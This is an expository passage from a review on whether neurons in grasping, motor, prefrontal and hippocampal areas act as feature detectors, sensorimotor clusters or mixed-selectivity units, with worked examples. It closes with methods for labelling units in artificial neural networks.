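Movement has little effect on the early visual cortex of monkeys, so neurons that combine sights with actions are more likely to lie between the visual areas and the muscles. Grasping, the best-studied case, depends on three connected areas: the anterior intraparietal area (AIP) in the parietal lobe, area F5 in the premotor cortex, and the hand area of the primary motor cortex (M1).

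### Shapes and grips

Murata and colleagues (2000), in *Selectivity for the shape, size, and orientation of objects for grasping*, recorded 132 AIP neurons that were active while monkeys handled objects. The monkeys grasped the objects in the light or in the dark, or only looked at them. Of these neurons, 101 fired less or not at all in the dark, which suggests they depended partly on vision. Sixty-six of the 101 also fired when the monkey only looked. The researchers tested 55 of the 66 with a ring, a cube, a cylinder, a cone, a sphere and a square plate, and 25 strongly preferred one shape. According to the review *Cortical processing of object affordances for self and others' action*, many such neurons preferred the same object whether the monkey looked at it or grasped it.

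Some neurons in area F5 of the monkey also respond both to the sight of an object and to grasping it. *Object representation in the ventral premotor cortex (area F5) of the monkey* (1997) found that most of the neurons that responded to the sight of objects were selective for one or a few of them, and that these neurons were selective for the same objects during grasping. The visual response occurred even when the monkey did not have to grasp anything.

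A neuron that fires both for the sight of a ring and for the grip that fits it may well be a sensorimotor cluster neuron, or it may just add the two signals, which would be ramp tuning. An object's shape also usually determines the grip, so a neuron that seems to prefer the ring may instead prefer the position of the fingers.

Schaffelhofer and Scherberger (2016) separated object shape from grip in *Object vision to hand action in macaque parietal, premotor, and motor cortices*. Two macaques grasped 48 objects and a handle while a glove tracked their hand movements and electrodes recorded from the parietal, premotor and motor cortices. Six "abstract" objects had different shapes but the same graspable part, so the monkeys held them all the same way. The monkeys had also learned to hold the handle either between finger and thumb or with the whole hand. The table gives the results for each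 monkey.

| Measure | AIP | F5 | M1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units that distinguished six objects needing different grips, on sight | 35%, 20% | 28%, 13% | Very few |
| Units that distinguished six objects needing the same grip, on sight | 35%, 17% | 18%, 4% | Very few |
| Mismatch between the population's activity and the hand's posture during the hold (0 is a perfect match) | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.65, 0.61 | 0.59, 0.48 |

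AIP distinguished the shapes about equally well whether or not they needed different grips. The two grips on the handle were the most different pair of hand postures in the experiment but produced the most similar activity in AIP. F5 briefly shared AIP's visual code, then switched to encoding the grip. During the grasp, F5 barely distinguished the six abstract objects. Activity in M1 tracked the posture of the hand.

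These results describe populations of neurons, and Schaffelhofer and Scherberger accept that some AIP cells may carry motor signals. The results still suggest that the grasping circuit mostly translates a visual code into a motor code in stages. F5 neurons take part in both codes, but largely at different times, whereas a cluster neuron should signal the whole situation at once.

*Modeling the shape hierarchy for visually guided grasping* notes that monkeys shape their hands wrongly for an object when researchers temporarily inactivate AIP. The brain therefore does use the information in AIP, which fits the idea that AIP encodes shape visually and other neurons turn that code into a grip. *Effect of viewing distance on object responses in macaque areas 45B, F5a and F5p* reports that many neurons in the posterior part of F5 preferred objects that were further away. This is harder to explain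 if the visual response in F5 is already a plan to grasp, because such a response should be stronger for objects within reach.

### Mirror neurons

Some F5 neurons fire both when a monkey grasps something and when it watches a person or another monkey do so. Giacomo Rizzolatti's group discovered these cells and called them mirror neurons. *Premotor cortex and the recognition of motor actions* (1996) proposes that their activity represents the observed action and is the basis for understanding it.

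The psychologist Cecilia Heyes and her colleagues argue that ordinary learning could produce mirror neurons, whatever they are used for:

1. A monkey grasps a nut, and F5 neurons that help to control the grip fire.
2. The monkey sees its own hand close, so visual neurons that respond to this sight fire at nearly the same time.
3. After many repetitions, the connections between the two groups become stronger.
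4. Someone else's hand looks much the same when it closes. The sight activates the visual neurons, which now activate the F5 neurons.

This account requires visual information about the monkey's own hand to reach F5, and *Activity in ventral premotor cortex is modulated by vision of own hand in action* reports that it does. The account also predicts that unusual experience will produce unusual mirror responses. In *Sensorimotor Learning Configures the Human Mirror System*, Caroline Catmur, Vincent Walsh and Heyes (2007) trained people to move their little finger when they saw an index finger move, and vice versa. Normally, watching an index finger move makes the observer's index-finger muscle easier to activate with a magnetic pulse to the brain. After the training, it made the little-finger muscle easier to activate instead.

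This is good evidence that learning can change mirror responses, but it comes from measurements of human muscles rather than single neurons, and it doesn't prove that learning creates the responses. Even if mirror neurons do come from learning, they could still be useful for understanding actions, just as reading is learned and helps people understand.

The learning account resembles the cluster account, since a neuron becomes tuned to a sight and an action that often occur together. But the resulting neuron also fires when the monkey sits still and watches a grasp. If it fires equally when the monkey itself grasps, it is a detector of grasps, because its activity does not distinguish who is grasping. A cluster neuron in the strict sense would fire much less without the monkey's own action. Alexander Kraskov and colleagues (2009) found F5 neurons, with axons running towards the spinal cord,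 whose firing depends more clearly on who is acting. They fired when the monkey grasped but were suppressed when it watched a grasp. The suppression may keep the monkey from copying the movement.

### Half a second of current

Researchers have long mapped motor cortex by passing small currents through it, usually for less than 50 milliseconds, which makes muscles twitch. Graziano, Taylor and Moore (2002), in *Complex Movements Evoked by Microstimulation of Precentral Cortex*, stimulated it in two monkeys for 500 milliseconds, about as long as a typical reach lasts and motor neurons fire during one.

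At one site, the current made the left hand close into a grip, turn towards the face and move to the mouth, and it made the mouth open. This happened on every trial, wherever the hand started. At 279 of 324 sites (86 percent), the current drove some part of the body to a repeatable final posture. The sites for the arm formed a rough map of the space around the monkey, with high hand positions towards one end and low ones towards the other. The map covered both the primary motor cortex and the neighbouring premotor cortex.

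Some of the sites contained neurons that respond to both touch and sight. One such neuron might respond to a touch on the arm and to objects within about 20 centimetres of it. In most of the arm neurons, the visual receptive field moves with the arm, so an object's position relative to the arm describes the stimulus better than its position on the retina. At one site, the neurons responded to a touch on the left temple and to objects near it. When the researchers stimulated this site, the monkey shut its left eye, grimaced, turned its head away and thrust out its left hand with the palm facing outwards. At all 50 sites with such responses, the evoked movement would have protected the part of the body where the neurons responded to touch and nearby objects.

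Graziano and colleagues think it unlikely that the monkeys were reacting to a sensation produced by the current, because the movements began within 33 milliseconds and also occurred under anaesthesia. When the current stopped, the monkeys went back to resting or eating, whereas they stayed agitated after a real threat to the face. Dylan Cooke and Graziano (2004), in *Super-Flinchers and Nerves of Steel*, found that monkeys reacted more strongly to a puff of air when a drug increased activity at these sites, and less strongly when a drug reduced it.

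These near-space neurons may be the best candidates for sensorimotor cluster neurons, since a sight, a touch and a suitable action are all linked to the same site. But the researchers measured the sensory responses and the movements separately, and the neurons fired for an approaching object even when the monkey did not defend itself. A detector of objects near the arm, connected to a circuit for moving the arm away, would explain the results just as well. To distinguish the two accounts, researchers would have to test whether the neuron's preferred stimulus changes with the defensive movement the monkey is making.

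### Are the movements artificial?

Graziano and colleagues warned that electrical stimulation is unnatural, and some of the movements they observed were unnatural too. A monkey already holding a piece of fruit moved its hand to the evoked posture and put the fruit in its mouth only after the current stopped. If an obstacle was in the way, the hand pressed against it until the stimulation ended.

Muscles can also bring a limb to the same posture from any starting point without any instruction about posture. A stretched muscle pulls harder, like a spring. Let θ be the bend of the elbow in degrees, with 0 for a straight arm and 120 for a fully bent one. In a simple model, the biceps bends the elbow with a force of a(120 − θ) and the triceps straightens it with a force of bθ, where a and b are how strongly the brain drives each muscle. The forces balance when

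θ = 120·a/(a + b).

If a = b, the elbow settles at 60 degrees. A straight arm bends to reach this angle and a fully bent arm straightens, although the signals to the muscles are the same in both cases.

Graziano and colleagues tested this possibility at one site by holding the arm in place and measuring muscle activity. When the arm was straight, the current activated the biceps and slightly relaxed the triceps. When the arm was bent, the current activated only the triceps. The output to the muscles therefore depended on the arm's position, which the simple model cannot explain.

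Darcy Griffin and colleagues disagreed after a larger 2014 study of muscle activity. They confirmed that the hand moves to one end point, but found that the evoked muscle activity was largely the same from different starting positions, much as in the spring model. The group had reported in 2011 that this kind of stimulation replaces the muscles' natural activity instead of adding to it. Other researchers have also evoked movements from parietal and touch areas of macaques, and many of those movements did not resemble any known natural action.

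Still, the evidence for the map does not come only from long trains of pulses. *Motor actions are spatially organized in motor and dorsal premotor cortex* (2023) also used optical imaging, which can show where activity occurs when a monkey reaches or grasps without stimulation. The stimulation results are good evidence that nearby neurons contribute to related movements, but they do not show what any single neuron signals, because the current activates many cells at once.

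### Fitting many movements onto a flat sheet

Motor cortex has a rough map of the body, in which the hand appears in several places and neurons for different muscles are mixed together. Aflalo and Graziano (2006), in *Possible Origins of the Complex Topographic Organization of Motor Cortex*, suggest that this layout results from keeping similar movements as close together as possible in three ways at once: by body part, by the position of the hand, and by type of common action, such as bringing food to the mouth.

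They used a Kohonen network, a form of competitive learning in which the units lie on a flat sheet. Here each input z is a movement, and the winning unit's neighbours learn along with it:

wⱼ ← wⱼ + η·hⱼ·(z − wⱼ),

where η is the learning rate and hⱼ is 1 for the winner and falls towards 0 for units further away on the sheet. Neighbouring units therefore come to represent similar movements.

A flat sheet cannot keep all similar movements together if they differ in many ways. Four units in a row have the same problem if they must cover the corners of a square. The best order is (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 0), which keeps neighbouring corners together except for (0, 0) and (1, 0), which end up at opposite ends of the row. With more dimensions, more neighbours are separated, and one part of the body can end up in several places on the sheet.

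The network produced three hand areas, arranged much like those in the primary motor cortex and in the dorsal and ventral premotor cortex of monkeys. Its maps of hand position also roughly matched the real ones. This suggests that the three requirements are enough to produce the map's main features, but Aflalo and Graziano already knew the map and chose the action categories themselves.

This model resembles the sensorimotor cluster account because common actions form clusters in a space of movements, but that space does not include what the animal sees. The model explains where movements are represented on the sheet, but gives little indication of whether a real neuron's response is a ramp or a bump.

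### Does motor cortex represent anything?

Much of the older research on motor cortex asked which property of a movement each neuron signals. In the 1980s Apostolos Georgopoulos found that many neurons fire most when the arm moves in one direction. Tsytsarev, Volnova and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding*, describe his method for predicting a reach. Each neuron gets an arrow in its preferred direction, with a length that depends on its firing, and the sum of the arrows gives the direction of the movement. The standard tuning curve is

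r = r₀ + k·cos(θ − θ₀),

where θ is the direction of the reach and θ₀ the preferred direction. This curve has a peak, but the cosine is also the product c·d of two arrows of length 1, one for the preferred direction and one for the movement. The neuron therefore has ramp tuning in the space of movement directions.

Mark Churchland, John Cunningham and colleagues (2012), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching*, proposed a different way to describe these neurons. Many of them change their preferred direction during a single reach, which makes it hard to say what they represent. Churchland and his colleagues treated the population's activity as a point that moves according to a rule of its own,

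dx/dt = Mx,

where x lists the firing rates relative to their averages and M is a fixed table of numbers. Preparing a reach sets the starting point, and the rule then generates the changing activity that drives the muscles. They found that the activity tended to rotate in the same way for different reaches.

For two neurons with activities x₁ and x₂, a simple rotation is dx₁/dt = −x₂ and dx₂/dt = x₁. Suppose a leftward reach starts at (1, 0) and a rightward reach at (0, 1). After a quarter turn, the leftward reach is at (0, 1) and the rightward reach is at (−1, 0). Neuron 2 fires more for the rightward reach at the start and more for the leftward reach after the quarter turn. It has no fixed preferred direction, but the rotation easily explains its activity.

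On this view, asking what a motor neuron encodes may be like asking what one gear in a clock encodes, and neither a feature nor a cluster would be a good label. But Mikhail Lebedev and colleagues (2019) showed that a similar rotation can appear whenever neurons reach their peaks one after another, so rotation is weak evidence for such a rule. Aneesha Suresh and colleagues (2020) looked for the same dynamics in M1 during grasping and did not find them. The two approaches are partly compatible, because the activity starts from a different point for different reaches and so carries information about the movement, even if the rule explains how that activity unfolds.

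### From the toad's tectum to the primary visual cortex

Studies of toads link visual neurons to an action more clearly. Jörg-Peter Ewert moved cardboard stripes in front of hungry toads. The toads turned towards a stripe and snapped at it when it moved lengthwise, like a worm, but mostly ignored the same stripe when it moved broadside. Certain neurons in the toad's tectum followed the same pattern, firing most for the worm-like stripe, less for a square and least for the broadside stripe.

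Ewert traced much of this selectivity to a neighbouring region, the pretectum, which inhibits the tectal neurons when a shape is large or moves broadside. After he destroyed the pretectum, the neurons lost their selectivity and the toads snapped at almost anything that moved. Stimulating the tectum electrically made toads turn or snap, which is the evidence of function that was missing for the frog's "bug perceivers". But the neurons kept their preferences in toads that could not move, so they are better described as detectors of prey-like movement than as neurons that signal a sight and a snap together. Ewert thought that snapping required several types of neuron to fire in combination.

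In mammals, the counterpart of the tectum is the superior colliculus, which helps control eye movements and receives signals directly from V1. Li Zhaoping proposed in the late 1990s that V1 uses this route to guide the gaze to whatever is most salient, or stands out most, in a scene. Her paper *A saliency map in primary visual cortex* (2002) explains how neurons tuned to edges could do this. V1 neurons with similar preferences suppress one another when their receptive fields are close together. In a field of vertical bars with one horizontal bar, the neurons that respond to the vertical bars suppress each other, while the neuron that responds to the horizontal bar receives little of this suppression.

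Suppose that one horizontal bar stands among vertical ones, and that suppression reduces the response to each vertical bar to 4 spikes per second, while the response to the horizontal bar is 10. All the bars are red, and the neurons that respond to red also suppress each other and fire at 5. The salience of a place is the highest response there, not the total, so it is 5 for each vertical bar and 10 for the horizontal one, and the eyes move to the horizontal bar. If one vertical bar stood among horizontal ones instead, its salience would be 10 and that of each horizontal bar would be 5. Where the eyes move does not depend on which feature the most active neuron responds to.

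V1 is the only visual area of the cortex with neurons that distinguish signals from the two eyes. If V1 guides the gaze, as Zhaoping hypothesized, an item shown to one eye among items shown to the other should attract the gaze, even though people usually cannot tell which eye an image came from. In one experiment, people searched for an O among many X's. One X was visible only to the right eye, and everything else only to the left. People's eyes often moved to that X before they moved to the O.

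This is strong evidence against the idea that only higher areas of the cortex guide the gaze. It is weaker evidence that V1 guides it, because the relay between the eye and V1 also keeps the two eyes' signals apart, and the colliculus receives some signals directly from the eyes. Brian White and colleagues (2017) found that neurons in the monkey's colliculus signalled salience earlier than those in V1. But Yin Yan, Zhaoping and Wu Li (2018) found that monkeys looked at an odd bar sooner on trials when V1 responded to it more strongly.

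If the hypothesis is right, a V1 neuron can be tuned to edges and still help move the eyes. The response that guides the eyes comes before the movement and depends on the image, so the neuron does not have to be tuned to an action. The same spikes can also reach areas that use them to identify shapes. A neuron can therefore have a direct route to a movement without being a sensorimotor cluster neuron.

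Joint tuning to sights and actions also occurs in areas behind motor cortex. AIP contains neurons with this tuning, and *Visual sensitivity at the service of action control in posterior parietal cortex* reports that most cells in V6A, a parietal area next to the visual cortex, are tuned to the type of grip even in the dark. But these areas help guide the arm and hand, so the results give little reason to expect the same tuning in the inferotemporal cortex. Most recordings of face cells there come from monkeys that only looked at pictures. Researchers could test for joint tuning by recording from the same inferotemporal neurons while trained monkeys respond to the same object with different actions.

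## Do neurons fall into groups, or does each one mix many variables?

Some experiments vary both what an animal sees and what it does, and measure each neuron's response in each situation. Researchers have used these responses to ask whether the neurons in an area fall into distinct types or whether each mixes influences in its own way. They also use the term "cluster", but to mean a group of similar neurons rather than a group of similar situations.

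### Clusters of situations and groups of neurons

Suppose a mouse runs slowly or fast along a corridor that is dim or bright. Eight neurons fire at these rates, in spikes per second:

| Neuron | Slow, dim | Slow, bright | Fast, dim | Fast, bright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| E, F | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| G, H | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

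Neurons A to D each fire in one kind of situation, but they do not form groups, because any two differ by the same amount. Neurons E to H do form two groups, since E responds identically to F, and G to H. If E and F keep firing faster as the mouse speeds up, and G and H do so as the corridor gets brighter, all four have ramp tuning and none signals a cluster of situations.

*Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (Posani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to plot such a table. Each neuron can be a point whose coordinates are its firing rates in each situation, or each situation can be a point whose coordinates are the neurons' firing rates. Tests for groups of neurons use the first kind of plot.

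The sensorimotor cluster account doesn't firmly predict whether neurons will form groups in this plot. If a thousand neurons had ten clusters between them, about a hundred would share each cluster and respond alike, so the neurons would form ten groups. There would be no groups if every neuron had its own slightly different cluster.

### Adding variables and combining them

A neuron has mixed selectivity if it depends on several task variables at once. The mixing is linear if the neuron just adds up their effects. For two variables x and y that can each be 0 or 1, this means

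r(1,1) + r(0,0) = r(1,0) + r(0,1).

The hypothetical kerb neuron fired at 10 spikes per second for a lift, 20 for an edge, 30 for both and 0 for neither. It mixes linearly, because its rate for both is the sum of its rates for each. A neuron that fires only when an edge and a lift occur together mixes nonlinearly.

The difference affects what later neurons can do. Let x be 1 if a kerb is in view and y be 1 if the foot is lifted. A walker who meets a kerb without lifting a foot will trip, and one who lifts a foot with no kerb will land awkwardly. A useful warning neuron would therefore fire for one but not both, a rule that logicians call exclusive-or. Suppose this neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and fires if the total T is above zero. If all its inputs come from neurons that add, the total always has the form

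T = αx + βy + γ.

The totals for the two cases that need a warning then sum to T(1,0) + T(0,1) = α + β + 2γ, and the totals for the two safe cases, T(0,0) + T(1,1), sum to the same amount. But the first sum must be positive and the second must be zero or less, so no choice of weights works, however many adding neurons there are.

One extra neuron that fires only for the combination, with r = xy, solves the problem. The warning neuron can now use T = x + y − 2xy − 0.5:

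| Kerb (x) | Lift (y) | xy | T | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | No |

The extra neuron behaves like a cluster neuron in these four cases, but it does not need bump tuning. A ramp with a threshold, r = max(0, x + y − 1), also gives 0, 0, 0 and 1. Nonlinear mixing is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a sensorimotor cluster neuron.

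Neurons that respond only to combinations also have a disadvantage. Suppose a later neuron in the mouse learns, in dim light, to respond to fast running. If it learned from neuron C, it will fail in bright light, where C is silent. Learning from neuron E instead would let it work in both. Posani and colleagues describe this trade-off in terms of dimensionality, the number of independent directions in which a population's activity varies. High-dimensional codes support more different tasks than low-dimensional ones but generalise less well to new situations.

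### Mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex

The best-known evidence for nonlinear mixing comes from the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that is important for planning and following rules. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) analysed recordings from monkeys that had to remember a sequence of objects. The researchers could decode each aspect of the task from the population even after removing single neurons' selectivity for that aspect. This is possible because a population can carry information that its individual neurons lack. For example, suppose x and y are each 0 or 1, and one neuron fires when x and y are equal while another fires when y is 1. Neither neuron's activity alone gives any information about x, but together they determine it.

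Rigotti and colleagues also found that the dimensionality of the activity fell on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. This would be expected if the monkeys relied on nonlinear mixing to do the task, but it doesn't prove that they did, because a lapse of attention could disturb both the activity and the behaviour.

Later work suggests that such mixing is less common than the theory might imply. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity* reports only limited nonlinear selectivity in the prefrontal and parietal cortex, with more in the prefrontal. The review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* describes linear mixing as rare too. Both kinds of mixing can be rare if many neurons depend on only one variable. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports that when monkeys compared numbers, some prefrontal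 neurons responded only to a number or only to the decision, and others to combinations. The exclusive-or example shows that a few nonlinear neurons may be enough.

Mixing also does not have to be an adaptation to the task. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* describes a simulated reservoir, a network whose internal connections are random and fixed. Of its 1,000 units, 99.9 percent showed mixed selectivity. As with place-like units in vision networks, a response that appears without any training for it is weak evidence of a special function. But in *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*, Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014) found that fixed random connections only partly explained the mixing in monkeys' prefrontal neurons. Their model matched the recordings better once it included learning that changed connections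 according to which neurons were active together.

Whether mixing counts as nonlinear also depends on how the experimenter describes the stimulus. Suppose a neuron fires in proportion to the area of a rectangle whose width and height can each be 1 or 2. Its responses to the four possible rectangles are 1, 2, 2 and 4. Since 1 + 4 is not 2 + 2, the effects of width and height don't simply add, and the neuron mixes them nonlinearly. If the rectangles are described by area instead, the same neuron responds linearly to one variable. Park (2026), in *Reframing Neural Selectivity Through Feature–Representation Compatibility*, showed that the same units in artificial networks seemed to mix features nonlinearly under one description of the stimuli and mostly linearly under another, which Park had matched to the network's activity. Some apparent mixing in the brain could likewise come from an unsuitable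 choice of variables.

### How to test for groups

If every neuron has its own random mixture of variables, the population should contain no distinct types. In *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014) looked for types in the posterior parietal cortex of rats that made decisions based on sights and sounds. One test they developed, PAIRS, treats each neuron's list of responses as an arrow, so neurons with similar responses have arrows that point in similar directions.

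1. Principal component analysis shortens each neuron's list to a few numbers, for instance eight.
2. For each neuron, the researchers find the few neurons whose arrows are closest in direction and average the angles to them.
3. The median of these averages is θ_data.
4. They repeat the calculation on thousands of artificial populations drawn from a Gaussian distribution, which has no groups, to get θ_random.
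5. The index is PAIRS = (θ_random − θ_data)/θ_random.

If the median angle is 10 degrees in the data and 30 degrees in the artificial populations, the index is (30 − 10)/30, or about 0.67. An index near zero means that neurons resemble their nearest neighbours no more than expected by chance. Raposo and colleagues found no evidence of categories in the parietal neurons. The population's activity also varied along different dimensions when the rat was deciding than when it was moving. The researchers concluded that the same neurons serve different purposes depending on the animal's current needs.

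The basic test can mistake an uneven spread for groups. If most neurons in an area depend strongly on one variable and weakly on the rest, their arrows lie close to one line. Neighbouring neurons then have small angles between them even if the strengths of their responses form a continuous range. *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making* describes a later version, ePAIRS, which deals with this by giving the artificial neurons the same variances and correlations as the real ones.

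Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, reached a different conclusion about the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobe involved in valuing options. According to *適切な意思決定を可能にする神経回路* (2019), a Japanese press release about the study, a rat smelled a mixture of two odours at a central port, then earned water by going left if one odour was stronger and right if the other was. The side with the larger reward switched every 80 trials, so the rat did best by following the odour when it was confident and choosing the side with the larger reward when it wasn't.

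The neurons fell into nine groups with distinct response profiles. Hirokawa and colleagues matched each profile to a variable in a simple model of choice, such as the rat's confidence in its decision. They also found that neurons sending axons to the striatum, a deeper structure involved in selecting actions, carried one variable, the overall value of the choice. This is stronger evidence for distinct groups than a statistical grouping alone, because these neurons send axons to the same place and also respond alike.

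Other recordings from orbitofrontal cortex also support the existence of groups. *Subpopulations of neurons in lOFC encode previous and current rewards* describes groups of neurons in rats doing another task, and one group responded much like the striatum-projecting neurons. *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* reports PAIRS indices between 0.67 and 0.70 for 2,380 cells in monkeys choosing between offers.

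The parietal and orbitofrontal results are compatible, because the two areas may differ. But the studies also used different tasks and measures, so measuring how much the results depend on the area requires surveying several areas with the same method.

### A survey of the mouse cortex

Posani and colleagues carried out such a survey with the International Brain Laboratory's recordings of mice turning a wheel to centre a grating. They used 13,733 neurons from 43 regions of the cortex. For each neuron, they fitted a model that predicted its firing from eight variables:

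- the side and contrast of the grating
- whether gratings were currently more common on the left or the right
- the mouse's choice and whether it earned a reward
- the movements of the wheel, the whiskers and the tongue

Each neuron thus became a point in an eight-dimensional space. In each region with at least 50 suitable neurons, the researchers used k-means to divide the points into groups. They scored the grouping by comparing each neuron's distance to members of its own group with its distance to neurons outside that group. They repeated this with artificial neurons drawn from a single Gaussian cloud with the same average, variances and correlations as the real ones.

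This comparison is needed because k-means, like competitive learning, divides even data that contain no groups. In one prefrontal region, the artificial neurons scored as well as the real ones, even though the sorted responses seemed to show clear types. Only the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex and a part of the primary touch area passed the test. Groups became less distinct with distance from the primary sensory areas. *Sequence Learning Induces Selectivity to Multiple Task Parameters in Mouse Somatosensory Cortex* also reports groups in a primary touch area, where neurons in trained mice were more alike than those in any of 10,000 random datasets.

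Some groups in the primary visual cortex depended mainly on whisker movements or on which side the grating had appeared on more often, so the groups do not look like a set of visual detectors. Another group depended on the grating's side, its contrast and the mouse's choice together. That group could still be visual, because the grating's side determines the correct choice.

Posani and colleagues also explain that if neurons fall into k groups, and all the neurons in a group respond identically, the population has at most k dimensions because each group acts like one neuron. Consistent with this, dimensionality was higher farther from the primary sensory areas, where the groups were less distinct.

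Yet a simple readout, a weighted sum of firing rates, could solve most tasks from any region. The researchers reduced four of the variables to two values each, which gave 16 situations, and tested how well the readout could separate them into two sets. In a smaller example, two variables, x and y, give four situations, which can be split into two pairs by x, by y or by exclusive-or (whether x and y differ). Neurons that simply add the effects of x and y support only the first two splits. In the real data, the measure of separability was above 90 percent of its maximum across all regions. This suggests that even areas with groups of neurons contain enough nonlinear mixing for flexible readouts, though it does not show that later neurons use such readouts.

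The survey may have missed some groups. Its model explained on average only 16 percent of the variance in a neuron's activity, and its eight variables left out confidence and overall value, which defined groups in the rat's orbitofrontal cortex. Groups appeared when the researchers pooled movement and touch areas that had none on their own, and when they pooled areas from the whole cortex, which they interpret as specialisation between areas. Pooling also adds neurons, which makes weak grouping easier to detect, but pooled prefrontal areas still showed no groups. According to Columbia University, the paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026, and the group is now looking for the same pattern in people.

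### Reaching for fifteen targets

Salimian, Grier and Kaufman (2026), summarised in eLife's *Dividing the cortex*, mapped part of the cortex more finely and got a different result. They trained six mice to reach for a drop of water at one of 15 positions, and recorded 39,398 neurons in two motor areas and in the touch areas for the forelimb, hindlimb and trunk. Between 14 and 30 percent of the neurons in each area changed their firing consistently during the task.

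They described each of these neurons with five measures:

- how long its response lasted
- whether it responded to a few targets or many
- how closely its response followed a straight line as targets got further from its best one
- whether its preferences stayed the same during the reach
- whether it peaked at the same time for every target

The neurons fell into four groups. The first was almost entirely in the secondary motor area, and its neurons responded to few targets and kept the same preferences throughout the reach. The second spanned both motor areas. The third covered parts of the primary motor cortex and the forelimb touch area, and its neurons responded briefly to most targets. The fourth centred on the hindlimb area. Where the groups overlapped, their neurons lay side by side.

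These groups reflect how neurons respond more than what they respond to, so they are consistent with the earlier failures to find categories. Two neurons that prefer targets on opposite sides can be in the same group if their responses are equally long and equally selective. The measures would also sometimes group a neuron that fires faster the further right the target is (a ramp) with one that fires most for targets in the middle of the array (a bump), because both responses can fall steadily with distance from the neuron's best target.

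The number of groups is also uncertain. When the researchers fitted all the neurons together, regardless of area, they found only three groups, and the one from the secondary motor area disappeared. They suggest it had too few members to show up.

### Place cells as bumps

Place cells are the clearest case of bump tuning. John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported them in 1971 in freely moving rats. Different cells fire in different parts of an enclosure, and each fires very little elsewhere. Like neurons A to D in the corridor example, they have localised responses but need not fall into groups that respond alike.

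Place cells fire most when an animal is in particular locations, so the localised responses in the cluster account are biologically plausible. But position usually varies continuously. If a rat visits every part of a box equally often, its positions form no clusters, yet its place cells still have peaks. A peak in a neuron's tuning is therefore not evidence that the animal's experience falls into separate clusters.

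The firing of some place cells depends on action as well as location. On a narrow track, many fire in a given place only when the rat runs in one direction. Emma Wood and colleagues (2000) trained rats to alternate between left and right turns at the end of a corridor, and found hippocampal neurons whose firing in the corridor depended on which turn came next. This firing could reflect a cluster of place and action, but because the turns alternated, it could also reflect a memory of the previous turn.

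Dmitriy Aronov, Rhino Nevers and David Tank (2017) came closer to the full claim in *Mapping of a non-spatial dimension by the hippocampal–entorhinal circuit*. Their rats held down a joystick to raise the pitch of a tone and had to let go within a target range. Some hippocampal neurons fired only around particular pitches as the tone rose. The response was much weaker when the rats heard similar tones without controlling them. The sensorimotor cluster account predicts a response like this, which depends on both a sensation and the action producing it. The result could still be a change of gain caused by attention or the expectation of a reward. Ruling this out would require varying how the joystick controls the tone and testing whether the neurons' preferred pitches move.

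### Mixtures that fit neither account

The orbitofrontal neurons come close to being feature detectors, if "feature" can include an internal quantity such as confidence. The joystick neurons most closely match a sensorimotor cluster.

Many other neurons fit neither description well. V1 neurons that add running speed to visual speed depend on action, but their firing changes steadily with the combined speed instead of marking out a cluster. A parietal neuron that depends a little on the sound, the sight and the choice has no obvious label in either account. In large enclosures, a place cell often fires in several separate places, much as polysemantic units in artificial networks respond to several apparently unrelated kinds of input. Calling such a cell a detector of several places or a sum of several clusters would not let us predict where else it fires.

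For these neurons, it may be more useful to ask what later neurons can compute from the population. Existing surveys cannot establish the shape of each neuron's response, because they seldom vary sight and action independently over enough values. Posani and colleagues used only two values per variable to measure dimensionality, too few to distinguish a response that rises steadily from one that peaks in the middle. The reaching task had 15 targets, but each required a different movement, so it is hard to separate the response to a target's position from the response to the reach.

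## Is a single unit the right thing to interpret in a trained network?

The activity of many neurons depends on several variables at once, which makes these neurons hard to label. Units in artificial networks can be hard to label for the same reason, but researchers can study them much more thoroughly because they can record every unit, present millions of inputs and inspect all the weights. This lets them investigate whether such units just need better labels or whether a single unit is the wrong thing to label.

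### How researchers label units

The quickest way to interpret a unit is to run a large collection of images or texts through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most. If they all show dog snouts, the researcher labels the unit "dog snout". As with neurons, the label depends on the collection, and it describes only the unit's strongest activations.

Another method optimises an image for the unit, as Walker and colleagues did for neurons in mouse V1. Starting from random noise x, each step changes the pixels so as to raise the unit's activation r:

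x ← x + η·∂r/∂x,

where η sets the size of each step. People find the results less helpful than natural images. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, describe experiments in which participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then guessed which of two new images would activate it strongly. Studies of this kind have consistently found natural images more informative than optimised ones.

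Both methods leave a person to decide what the images have in common. David Bau and colleagues automated that step in *Network Dissection* (2017), using pictures in which people had marked regions by object, part, material, texture or colour. For each unit, they found the places where its activation was in the top 0.5 percent, and compared these with the regions for each concept:

overlap = (area in both)/(area in either).

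Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector of its best-matching concept if the overlap between them, the shared area divided by the combined area, exceeded 0.04. For example, if a unit is active over 100,000 pixels, lamps cover 80,000 and the two share 30,000, the overlap is 30,000/150,000 = 0.2. The 0.04 threshold is low, because when the two areas are the same size, a unit passes with only about 8 percent of its active area on the concept.

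They also applied a random rotation to a layer's activations, which keeps all the information but replaces each unit with a weighted sum of many units. After the rotation, far fewer concepts had a detector. A single unit is therefore more likely to match a concept than a random direction is, though a well-chosen direction might do better still.

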